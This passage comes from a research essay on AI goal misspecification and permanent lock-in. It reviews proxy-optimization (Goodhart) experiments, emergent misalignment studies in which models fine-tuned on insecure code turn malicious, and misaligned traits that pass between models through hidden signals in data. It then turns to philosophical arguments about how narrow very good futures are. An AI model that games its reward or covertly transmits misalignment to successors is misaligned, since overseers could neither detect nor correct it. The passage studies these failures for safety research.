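| Task and flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: speed replaces commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
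| Pandemic: political costs left out | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment put first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes: apparent watering also counts | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The harm from optimizing the proxy was 1.8 times the benefit of optimizing the true objective in the pandemic simulation, and about 41 times in the traffic simulation. All four proxies looked reasonable under ordinary behavior, and designers could not have predicted the size of the loss from that or from the direction of the flaw.

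The penalty in the fourth column discourages the system from reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose the correlation between proxy and truth is $r$, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new distribution of situations is from the old one. With both rewards in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}\right).$$

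If $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4, even a proxy gain of 1.2 does not guarantee any true gain. The penalties that did best on the true objective achieved 84% of the available improvement in the traffic task, 86% in the insulin task and only 21% in the pandemic task. Real designers can't observe the true objective, so they couldn't choose a penalty this way. The method also keeps the system close to ordinary behavior, which limits its benefits, as with a quantilizer.

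*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction is an apparent exception, but they could fit their curve only because they had the gold score at every stage, and the designers of a permanent AI have no such score for whole futures.

### Whether a narrow flaw stays narrow

The experiments described so far optimize a flawed objective. In other experiments, researchers give a language model a narrow flaw and test whether other flaws appear. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security holes. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers about harming people and taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

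Their controls suggest that the effect came from training the model to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it, rather than from the code alone. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code when the data presented it as educational.

The most extensive replication, Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), found the effect much less often. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues' figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen for their interesting results, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They wrote 240 new prompts and trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on either insecure or secure code. They counted only the difference between the two versions, because any extra training can weaken a model's alignment somewhat.

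GPT-4o showed the effect clearly, with misalignment 13 percentage points higher on the new prompts and 23 points higher on a test of deception. But only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. In the worst case, the largest model's average alignment score was 4.4 points lower on a ten-point scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The two models affected in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters, and across all 13 models the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67).

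Models had usually learned most of the coding task before the wider misalignment appeared, which gives some reason for optimism. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried other training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible because stopping early slightly reduces performance on the task.

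Such repairs may not remove the flaw. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved like the fully trained version when given hostile prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar results. In one, three mitigations used in production reduced misalignment, but it reappeared after certain triggers, some of them entirely benign. If such a model became permanent, its designers might not know what would trigger the misalignment, even after checking the model thoroughly.

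Training without malicious content can also cause broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which models taught to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored became more broadly misaligned, though the effect was weak or absent in the two smaller models tested. Flaws can also pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. An AI that trains its own successors could pass on an error that people inspecting the training data would miss.

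The measurements are fairly rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores for the same answers change substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The kind of damage also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

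Errors in a nearly right goal may not be independent. In the earlier calculation, a goal with 100 independent errors, each with a 1% chance of being ruinous, had a 37% chance of having no ruinous ones. If a single cause made the errors either all ruinous or all harmless, that chance would be 99%. Shared causes can therefore make ruin less likely at a given rate per error, but when ruin happens, many things go wrong at once. Emergent misalignment shows that shared causes exist in some large models. It doesn't show how common they are among the accidental errors of careful developers, because the experimenters chose the flaw.

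### Whether language models already know human values

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay that language models already understand human values well. If so, designers could use that understanding directly instead of writing a list of values. Someone in an online discussion proposed that a language model trained on many moral opinions could score possible futures by whether people would find them more beautiful than today's world. Like Grace's argument about faces, this suggests that a learned goal would seldom leave out something as important as consciousness.

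Another participant posted responses from GPT-3, an early model, and some were sensible. One advised against moving permanently into a simulation of perfect bliss because life there would be false and cost people their individuality. But when given a question written to trick it, GPT-3 answered that taking $50 from an old woman's purse was good if she could afford the loss. Newer models would probably do better on such questions, so the debate has moved away from whether AI systems can predict what people approve of.

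A common reply is that an AI can understand a value without having it. A paperclip maximizer could know exactly what people value and make paperclips anyway. Defenders of the proposal answer that if the language model's scores are the AI's goal, understanding and valuing coincide. But they concede that training may not produce an AI that really pursues those scores.

Critics also doubt that the scores would stay accurate under strong optimization. As with Grace's faces, the search would favor outcomes that the learned model overrates, and safeguards against unfamiliar cases might fail in the same way. The uniform error bound offers little reassurance, because people have discussed very few of the futures the AI could bring about. Defenders reply that models become more robust as they get larger, so the outcome depends on whether robustness improves faster than the AI's ability to find mistakes.

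In Gao and colleagues' reward model experiments, larger proxies withstood more optimization, which supports the defenders. But in Aouad and colleagues' model, the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the amount of feedback. If that pattern held for judgments about whole futures, a permanent AI with centuries to search would probably optimize beyond the useful amount.

Participants similarly disagreed about moving from words to actions. One argued that a goal could be safe in a chatbot and unsafe in a robot, because more ways to affect the world mean more opportunities to exploit any difference from human values. An AI would also have to keep recognizing what counts as a person while technology changed people radically. Another participant expected the gap to be small, and thought AI systems that follow instructions and accept correction would hardly need exact values.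 That may be right, but only until lock-in, after which the AI's goals can no longer be corrected.

### From short answers to whole futures

The strongest search in these experiments kept the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000. Suppose one answer in a million is terrible but gets the highest possible proxy score, like the thin spikes in Cross and colleagues' proof. A search through 60,000 answers would miss it about 94% of the time, and the experimenters would record a success. Gao and colleagues also note that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

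The gold scores are also imperfect. Gao and colleagues point out that even human labels can differ from what people really want, and their design doesn't capture this gap. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a chatbot experiment that treated a larger reward model as the true objective. They didn't train a chatbot directly on that model because they had found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

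No one can convert the measured losses into a share of the future's value either. In the chatbot experiment, the gold score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when Laidlaw and colleagues optimized the smaller reward model without a penalty. Reward models learn only which answers are better than others, so their scores have no natural zero. If a score of 0 were as bad as extinction, the fall would be a loss of 44%. Adding 100 to every score would make it a loss of 6% without changing the chatbot's behavior.

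## The argument that very good futures are a narrow target

Estimating how much of the future's value an error in an AI's goal would lose requires a view about how good the possible futures are. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill survey such views and ask what fraction of the futures open to humanity are mostly-great. They weight each future by its probability, assuming that humanity survives but makes no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They conclude that the fraction is very small on most plausible moral views. If they are right, an AI could have a goal close to human values and still miss most of the available value.

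*No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view fussy if very few of these futures (say, less than 1%) are mostly-great on that view, and easygoing if many are. It compares reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The paper is about the size of the island, and a companion essay is about how well the ship can navigate.

### Flaws that abundance would not remove

MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a society they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, and bargaining has replaced war. Nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their intuitions strongly favor a guarantee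 of this society over a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they think these intuitions are mistaken.

One reason comes from history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. People with very different moral outlooks also see a catastrophe in the present, but disagree about what it is. Some point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, others to the decline of faith or to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. This is good evidence that a society can overlook a grave flaw, but weaker evidence that a rich and well-informed society would, because abundance might remove many of these evils even if no one aimed at the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill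 therefore look for flaws that could remain when everyone gets most of what they want for themselves.

The small size of common-sense utopia could be such a flaw. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times as valuable as one solar system of them. But a larger population wouldn't make the existing people better off, so they would have no reason to complain that theirs is small. Theories of population ethics disagree about which large population would be best. If only total wellbeing counts, the best future might contain an enormous number of beings, each less happy than the people in common-sense utopia. On critical-level views, a life improves the world only if its lifetime wellbeing exceeds a positive threshold, so a huge population of happy but very short-lived beings could make the world worse.

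Common-sense utopia could also fail its digital minds, which might vastly outnumber its biological people. If people owned these minds like software, the minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if none of them suffered. If death is bad in itself, switching them off could do enormous harm. But if digital minds had full voting rights, they could multiply faster than humans and soon control society, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter.

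A third possible flaw is a mistaken account of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only conscious experience makes a life go well. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want. These accounts have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education help people on all of them. A civilization that could design new minds would have to choose between them, because a future of machines in constant bliss, with no friends and no knowledge, might be close to ideal for a hedonist and nearly worthless on an objective-list view. The AI that leaves understanding out of its goal makes a serious mistake if knowledge is good in itself, but a hedonist could approve of the comforting falsehoods it tells people.

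Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes, such as banning the most valuable goods or filling the universe with copies of one excellent life. Some would look tiny in a description of an AI's goal. Suppose that all years matter equally, but a permanent AI gives each year 2% less weight than the year before. It gives the whole future only as much weight as 50 present years. To gain one unit of value next year, it would give up half a unit in every year after the second century. A civilization that lasted a million years would lose about 500,000 units in that trade.

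Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that mostly-great futures seem closer than they are. People often expect to be content once they reach some goal, then reset their expectations when they get there. But wanting more after reaching common-sense utopia doesn't show that it had less than half of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves warn that experience and theory do little to constrain anyone's judgments about such distant futures.

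### Value as a product of factors

To explain how one flaw could remove most of a future's value, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any level between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the expected value is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. The product can be low even when the factors' average is high. In their example, six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

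Mostly-great futures are rare in the toy model. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.9th percentile, which scores 0.48. About 1.6% of futures are worth at least half that much. If the standard is instead a perfect score of 1, only about 0.08% reach half of it.

They support the model with two examples from ordinary life. The richest people tend to have done well on every factor that contributes to wealth, and they can be hundreds of times richer than people who did well on most. Someone with good health, work and relationships but severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the best-off. These examples show that factors often multiply, but the second also suggests a limit, because such a life may be much worse than it could be and still be well worth living. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the expected value with five factors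 would be $0.75^5$, or about 0.24, which is about eight times as high as in the original model.

The model also describes futures that nobody steers, whereas an AI with a nearly right goal would presumably do well on most factors. The table multiplies the factors for such an AI in the same way.

| Levels of the factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Twenty at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
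| Twenty at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Nineteen at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

If a perfect score is feasible, an AI that gets five factors 90% right produces a mostly-great future, but one that gets twenty factors 90% right loses seven-eighths of the value. A single factor at 0.1 limits the product to 0.1, however well the AI does on the others. If no feasible future can score above 0.48, the AI in the first row has already exceeded the supposed maximum.

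The number of factors means little without a rule for dividing them. If an AI scores 0.9 on each of five factors, splitting each factor into four equal parts gives twenty factors at about 0.974, and the future's value is still 0.59. Saying that an AI is 90% right on every factor is therefore informative only if one also says how much of what matters each factor covers. The product model illustrates fragility but is not independent evidence for it, because the model assumes that a zero on any one factor makes the whole future worthless.

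Carl Shulman objected that if the future's value is extremely fragile, improving it might not be worth much effort. If value is a product of very many factors, correcting a few still leaves many wrong. Raising the outcome from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but it adds almost no value compared with preventing a disaster in a world that would otherwise reach the optimum. MacAskill replied that the objection holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. He added that people could concentrate on worlds that already have all but one factor right.

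A nearly right AI could produce a world with four factors at 1 and the fifth at 0.1. If the future's value is the product of all five, raising the fifth to 1 would add 0.9. With the other four at 0.5, the same correction would add only about 0.06. So under this model, the last correction before lock-in may be worth much more than the earlier ones.

### When value grows in proportion to resources

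The product model shows how most value could be lost, but it does not establish that value takes that form. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more systematically by surveying how the greatest achievable value could grow with the resources that humanity controls.

On linear views, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia, confined to one of about $10^{22}$ star systems, would achieve around $10^{-22}$ of that value if every system could support as much. The score of 0.0001 in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration of moral uncertainty is very generous by comparison.

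Using all the galaxies would not be enough to make a future very good, because some uses of a galaxy may be far better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to be heavy-tailed, like city sizes and scientific citations, with a few uses many times better than nearly all the rest. If value is linear in resources, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a simple experience of bliss.

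The evidence that experiences are fat-tailed in this way is suggestive at most. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both were probably exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a ratio of two is modest, and intensity may not measure value. The strongest consideration may be that we know very little about minds very different from ours, which might be capable of much better experiences.

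Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty alone is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best experiences are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones and a 90% chance that they are only twice as good. On average, the best experiences are then about 100 times as good. But an ordinary experience achieves, on average, about 45% of the value of the best, because it achieves 50% in the more likely case. Uncertainty therefore makes searching for the best experiences look very worthwhile, but it doesn't imply that ordinary experiences probably achieve only a hundredth of the best.

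On a linear view, the value of a future under a permanent AI is the share of resources the AI uses multiplied by how good its use is compared with the best. An AI that reaches 90% of the galaxies and gets 30% of the possible value from each achieves 0.27 of the best possible value. One that reaches all of them but fills them with minds a thousandth as good as the best achieves 0.001, even if all of those minds are happy and free.

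Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this hard to accept. Someone could hold a linear view about which outcomes are better and still accept a moral rule against taking such gambles. Even so, Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that there is something wrong with valuing the gamble so highly, and this is one reason to consider views on which value has a ceiling.

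### Views with a ceiling

Whether a ceiling on value makes very good futures easy to reach depends on what the ceiling applies to. With some ceilings, humanity could get close to the limit using a small part of the available resources.

The most natural bounded view puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. But the universe may be infinite, or at least far larger than the part we can observe, and it probably contains many other civilizations. If so, humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly. A curve that bends toward a ceiling is almost straight over a very short stretch, so on this view value is almost linear over the range humanity can affect.

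A formula can illustrate this. Let $x$ be the share of reachable resources that humanity uses well, and let $a$ be the size of its potential contribution compared with the scale on which value levels off. One possible curve is

$$v(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-ax}}{1 - e^{-a}}.$$

If humanity's contribution is tiny, with $a$ equal to one millionth, half the resources give 50.00001% of the best feasible value. If $a = 10$, half the resources give 99.3% and even a tenth gives 63%. The first case requires an enormous universe with plenty of value elsewhere, or room for it. If humanity were the only civilization and the universe's total value had a low ceiling, the value humanity could add would also have a low ceiling.

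Very good futures are easier to reach in a large universe if the ceiling on value applies to the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. The ceiling has to be low enough for common-sense utopia to get near it, or the view will again be almost linear. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even these views are usually fussy, because futures contain bad things as well as good ones.

One way to value a future is to total the goods and the bads separately, apply a ceiling to each total, and subtract the second result from the first. Let $h(n) = 1 - 2^{-n}$ be the value of $n$ star systems like common-sense utopia, so one such system reaches half the ceiling. If bads count symmetrically, a future with $G$ good systems and $B$ equally bad ones is worth $h(G) - h(B)$. Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling makes it worth $h(G - B)$ instead. The table applies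 both methods to a civilization of $10^{22}$ star systems.

| Bad star systems | Separate totals | Bads subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 |

If goods and bads are totalled separately, one part in $10^{22}$ of bads is enough to halve the value of an otherwise perfect universe. The same share of today's global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. The damage is greater if bads weigh more than goods. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering deserve around four to ten times the weight of goods. If the disvalue of bads has no limit, enough suffering outweighs any utopia.

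Raising the ceiling does not help, because on the symmetric version one star system of bads subtracts exactly as much value as one common-sense utopia adds, namely $h(1)$. Making that loss negligible also makes common-sense utopia nearly worthless. So someone who considers common-sense utopia close to ideal and totals goods and bads separately has to treat one terrible star system as a disaster, even when $10^{22}$ others are wonderful.

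One participant in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* rejected totaling goods and bads separately because it is unclear what to add up. If the units are moments, every toothache counts as a bad, even in a wonderful life. If the units are whole lives, a civilization in which every life is good overall has no bads. If the units are galaxies, a civilization could contain many miserable lives and still have no bads. The figure of one part in $10^{22}$ therefore depends on the choice of unit, which the view doesn't specify.

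### Objections to the easygoing view

That leaves views that subtract bads from goods first and then put a low ceiling on the value humanity itself can contribute. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that these views are probably easygoing, since even a future with a significant share of bads can be mostly-great. But they think such views are a small fraction of the possible ones, and they raise several objections to them.

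One objection applies to any view that puts a ceiling on the value of humanity's contribution. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 5, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 either way, so the universe ends up worth 5 or 10. Plan B adds 11 if the rest is worth 0 and nothing if it is worth 5, so the universe ends up worth 11 or 5. Plan B is at least as likely as plan A to reach any given total, and more likely to reach a total above 10. Yet someone whose ceiling makes a contribution of 11 worth less than twice a contribution of 5 would prefer plan A. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance. Defenders can reply that people are responsible for what their own civilization does, but that may tell us more about responsibility than about which universe is better.

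Another objection is that a tiny change can decide whether a future counts as mostly-great. If a future contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them exactly, its total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the total to the value of that utopia, which makes the whole future mostly-great. It seems strange that a single star could make so much difference among millions of galaxies.

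A participant in the forum discussion proposed avoiding this problem by defining value as average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. The leveling off would not apply to negative totals. Under this definition, adding one happy star system to millions of galaxies barely changes the average, so value stays close to zero. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But MacAskill objected that the proposal still has to concern humanity's contribution rather than the whole universe. It also makes the value of one part of the world depend on what happens in the others.

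The proposal is also less easygoing than it looks, because once the population is large, extra resources can't compensate for low average wellbeing. If the best feasible minds are ten times as well off as the people in common-sense utopia, that society can achieve at most about a tenth of the best feasible value. So the proposal brings back the question of how much better than ours the best possible lives could be.

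Moorhouse and MacAskill's final objection is that easygoing views may imply that human extinction is preferable. If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a near certainty of a wonderful one. For example, if the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, a 0.02% chance of it has an expected value of −2, which a 99.98% chance of a best feasible future cannot offset. A lower limit would avoid this conclusion, but then someone in a world already close to that limit would have to accept vast amounts of further suffering for a small chance of canceling out everything bad. The objection matters for decisions under risk, but it doesn't reduce the score of a particular nearly right lock-in that contains little or no suffering.

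The survey therefore supports fussiness less strongly than a count of the options suggests. Few of the formulas Moorhouse and MacAskill consider are easygoing, but formulas have no natural weights, and one of the easygoing ones could be the view most people would accept after long reflection. Each alternative to the easygoing views has consequences that many people would reject, such as gambling away common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something larger. The survey, like their scale of value, also leaves out views on which some futures can't be compared. Still, Moorhouse and MacAskill make it hard to believe that common-sense utopia is close to ideal without also accepting something strange.

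### From unsteered futures to an AI that steers

These views can disagree completely about the same AI. In the table, a stay-at-home AI builds one common-sense utopia and leaves the other star systems empty. A wasteful AI fills all $10^{22}$ systems with good lives but gets only a tenth of the possible value from each. A careless AI makes nearly every system ideal but leaves ten systems full of suffering. For views that bound humanity's own contribution, the calculations use the curve $h$ from the previous table.

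| View of value | Stay-at-home AI | Wasteful AI | Careless AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about $10^{-22}$ | 0.1 | almost 1 |
| Ceiling on the whole universe | about $10^{-22}$ | 0.1 | almost 1 |
| Ceiling on humanity's part, separate totals | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.001 |
| Ceiling on humanity's part, bads subtracted first | 0.5 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

An AI that learned present-day moral intuitions might well resemble the stay-at-home AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people are often insensitive to scale, for instance when asked how much they would give to help different numbers of beneficiaries. On a linear view, an AI that copied this insensitivity faithfully would lose nearly all of the future's value. Its goal might match what its makers said they wanted, but after long reflection they might have chosen a larger civilization.

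None of this shows that a nearly right AI would probably miss the target. The distribution in *No Easy Eutopia* covers futures in which nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it turns out to be. In the companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call it a mistake to infer from a narrow target that great futures are very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. Natural selection has also produced wings more than once, although very few possible genomes code for them.

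An AI trained on human values would also aim for the outcomes it scores highest, rather than choose at random. If the best possible arrangement of a star system is worth 1 and the AI scores every arrangement within 0.05 of its true value, the uniform bound described earlier guarantees that it chooses one worth at least 0.9. On a linear view, repeating that choice in every system gives a future worth at least 0.9, so a larger universe does not increase the proportional loss. Even if only one arrangement in a trillion is worth at least 0.9, the AI will choose one of them, while a random draw would almost certainly miss them.

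The aircraft analogy is too optimistic about lock-in, though. Engineers learned from many failed machines, and natural selection discarded many useless mutations, but no one could correct a permanent AI whose goal was slightly wrong. It would be like a ship that steers perfectly by a slightly wrong chart. A one-degree error in heading puts a ship about 2 kilometers off course after 100 kilometers and about 175 kilometers off after 10,000. Whether the ship reaches the island depends on the size of the error and the length of the voyage, as well as the size of the island.

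Training on human values would probably reduce some errors much more than others. People's behavior gives abundant evidence that they dislike pain and want friends, but little evidence about whether blissful machines without friends would be better than rich human lives, because nobody has had to choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare theories of wellbeing to mathematical functions that pass through the same few points and diverge everywhere else. An AI could fit every available human judgment and still learn the wrong function. Its factors might be close to 1 where human experience is a good guide, but it might do little better than chance on population size or the treatment of digital minds.

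The factors may also be correlated. Moorhouse noted in his comment on Shulman's objection that correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. If all five factors in the toy model always had the same level, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high as with independent factors. Correlation matters much less when the factors are already high. Suppose an AI has twenty factors, each equally likely to take any level between 0.9 and 1. The expected product is about 0.36 if they are independent and about 0.42 if they are always equal. A nearly right AI would gain more from raising its weakest factors than from making all the factors perfectly correlated.

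An AI that keeps reflecting on its values could do better than one with a fixed list of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a society run by AI systems might reach a near-best future if those systems discovered the right moral view and wanted to act on it. But they doubt that shared human preferences alone would lead different people to the same narrow target. They think something about the world would have to lead very different minds to the same view, such as much stronger arguments for the correct moral view than for its rivals. In that case, an AI that starts out somewhat wrong but responds to those arguments could correct itself, and making its procedure for moral reflection permanent would preserve more value than making its first conclusions permanent. If nothing leads different minds to agree, the same reflection could take the AI further from what humans would come to value.

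The AI's outcome should also be compared with what humanity would otherwise achieve. MacAskill expects that a civilization that survives this century will, on average, achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. In the product model, an AI that scores 0.9 on each of twenty factors achieves about 12% of that value, if a perfect score is feasible. Such an AI could therefore lose most of the future's potential value and still do no worse than MacAskill expects humanity to do without it.

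### Whether to aim for a target one will probably miss

Some readers question whether anyone should aim for so small a target. In April 2026, Tremlett invited readers of an online forum to discuss the essays with Moorhouse (*Better Futures Highlight Week*, 2026). One participant accepted that the best futures are rare but preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters. He argued that, on Moorhouse and MacAskill's own analysis, people who aim for the island will probably miss it. They might do better to improve the ship so that it reliably moves toward better waters, and settle for a region that is very good, stable and easier to reach.

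Moorhouse replied that he does not recommend choosing the plan with the highest chance of a great future. Such a plan might concentrate power in the hope that whoever holds it makes the right decisions, and do great harm if they don't. He sees great futures as a useful guide to which actions have high expected value, though he said the action with the highest expected value may not be the right one. He hopes that aiming for great futures and gradually improving ordinary ones call for similar measures in practice, since preventing extreme concentrations of power seems good for both. The participant, however, pointed to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

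Lock-in makes that conflict harder to avoid. People who can still change course can reach a good future and keep looking for a better one, but the designers of a permanent AI have to make a final choice. Suppose one goal has a 20% chance of producing a best feasible future and an 80% chance of producing one as worthless as extinction, while another is certain to produce common-sense utopia. The gamble has an expected value of 0.2. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.5, the designers should choose it. If it is worth $10^{-22}$, the gamble is better by a factor of $2 \times 10^{21}$. Aiming for the safer outcome is therefore good advice on easygoing views, but on linear views it gives up almost all the expected value.

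A low score can also be misleading. Moorhouse warned in the same discussion that a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one could still contain more joy, freedom and discovery than all of human history, and that the people in it would have just as much reason to be glad of their lives even though a better future had been possible.

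## What mixed goals and bargaining would preserve

Designers unsure which account of what is good is right could give a permanent AI a goal with several parts, and a flawed training process might produce such a mixture by accident. An AI whose goal is 90% human may not keep 90% of the future's value, because the share it keeps depends largely on how each part of the goal responds to extra resources.

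### A goal with two parts

Suppose an AI gives weight $w$ to human values and weight $1 - w$ to something people find worthless but harmless, such as paperclips. It has a fixed stock of resources and spends a share $x$ of it on human values. It chooses $x$ to maximize

$$w\,u(x) + (1 - w)\,u(1 - x),$$

where $u$ describes how much either part of the goal gains from its share. This model and its arithmetic are a simple illustration, not a published result.

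If $u$ is linear, every extra galaxy adds the same amount, so the AI spends everything on the part of its goals with more weight. The human share is $w$ if $u$ is a logarithm, and $w^2/(w^2 + (1 - w)^2)$ if $u$ is a square root.

| Returns on both parts | Human share if $w = 0.1$ | Human share if $w = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 100% |
| Square root | about 1.2% | about 98.8% |
| Logarithmic | 10% | 90% |

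So of these three goals, only the logarithmic one turns a weight of 90% into 90% of the resources. If value is linear in resources, the fraction of possible value achieved equals the human share of resources, provided the AI uses that share as well as possible. The AI that gives human goals a weight of 10% then achieves 0, 0.012 or 0.1, depending on which of the three goals it has. If humanity's contribution to value has a low ceiling, 1.2% of $10^{22}$ star systems is enough to get very close to that ceiling, so every nonzero share in the table is worth almost 1.

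The weights also mean little until someone fixes the units. Suppose a galaxy of paperclips adds ten times as much to its part of the goal as a galaxy of flourishing people adds to theirs. With linear returns and $w = 0.9$, a galaxy of people scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a galaxy of paperclips scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the AI makes only paperclips, even though its goal is nominally 90% human. With square-root returns, the same change lowers the human share only from 98.8% to 89%, and with logarithmic returns it doesn't affect the share.

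The value of the two parts may also grow differently with the number of galaxies each gets, and this can matter far more than their weights. Suppose an AI has 20 billion galaxies and a goal that is 90% human, and that the human part grows with the square root of its galaxies while the paperclip part grows linearly. The AI gives the human part only about 20 galaxies, because each further galaxy adds more to its goal as paperclips. If the human part instead grows linearly and the paperclip part grows with the square root, people get all but about 20 galaxies, even when the goal is only 10% human.

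The same pattern matters for a hope Carlsmith mentions, that people with plenty for themselves will devote the rest to goals they share with others. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very rich people would spend most of their wealth on whichever desire levels off slowest, which could be a desire for more copies of themselves or for galaxies to collect. They estimate that billionaires, who hold around $16 trillion, give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their wealth might earn in a year.

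Real people may not maximize a weighted sum. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that donors seldom give more when they learn how much good a charity does per dollar, as if they had set aside a fixed fraction of their income for good causes. One can model such a person as two sub-agents that bargain over the budget. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, with exponents to represent unequal bargaining power. Here that product is $x^w(1 - x)^{1 - w}$, which is largest at $x = w$. So an AI that combined its two linear parts this way would spend 90% of its resources on human values if $w = 0.9$ and 10% if $w = 0.1$, whereas maximizing a weighted sum would give everything to one side.

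### Arrangements that serve two value systems

If two value systems respond differently to resources, one division can nearly satisfy both. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. It compares giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. If the resources are 20 billion galaxies, the human share of that split is 2 million. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as the best policy. The paper suggests that from an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

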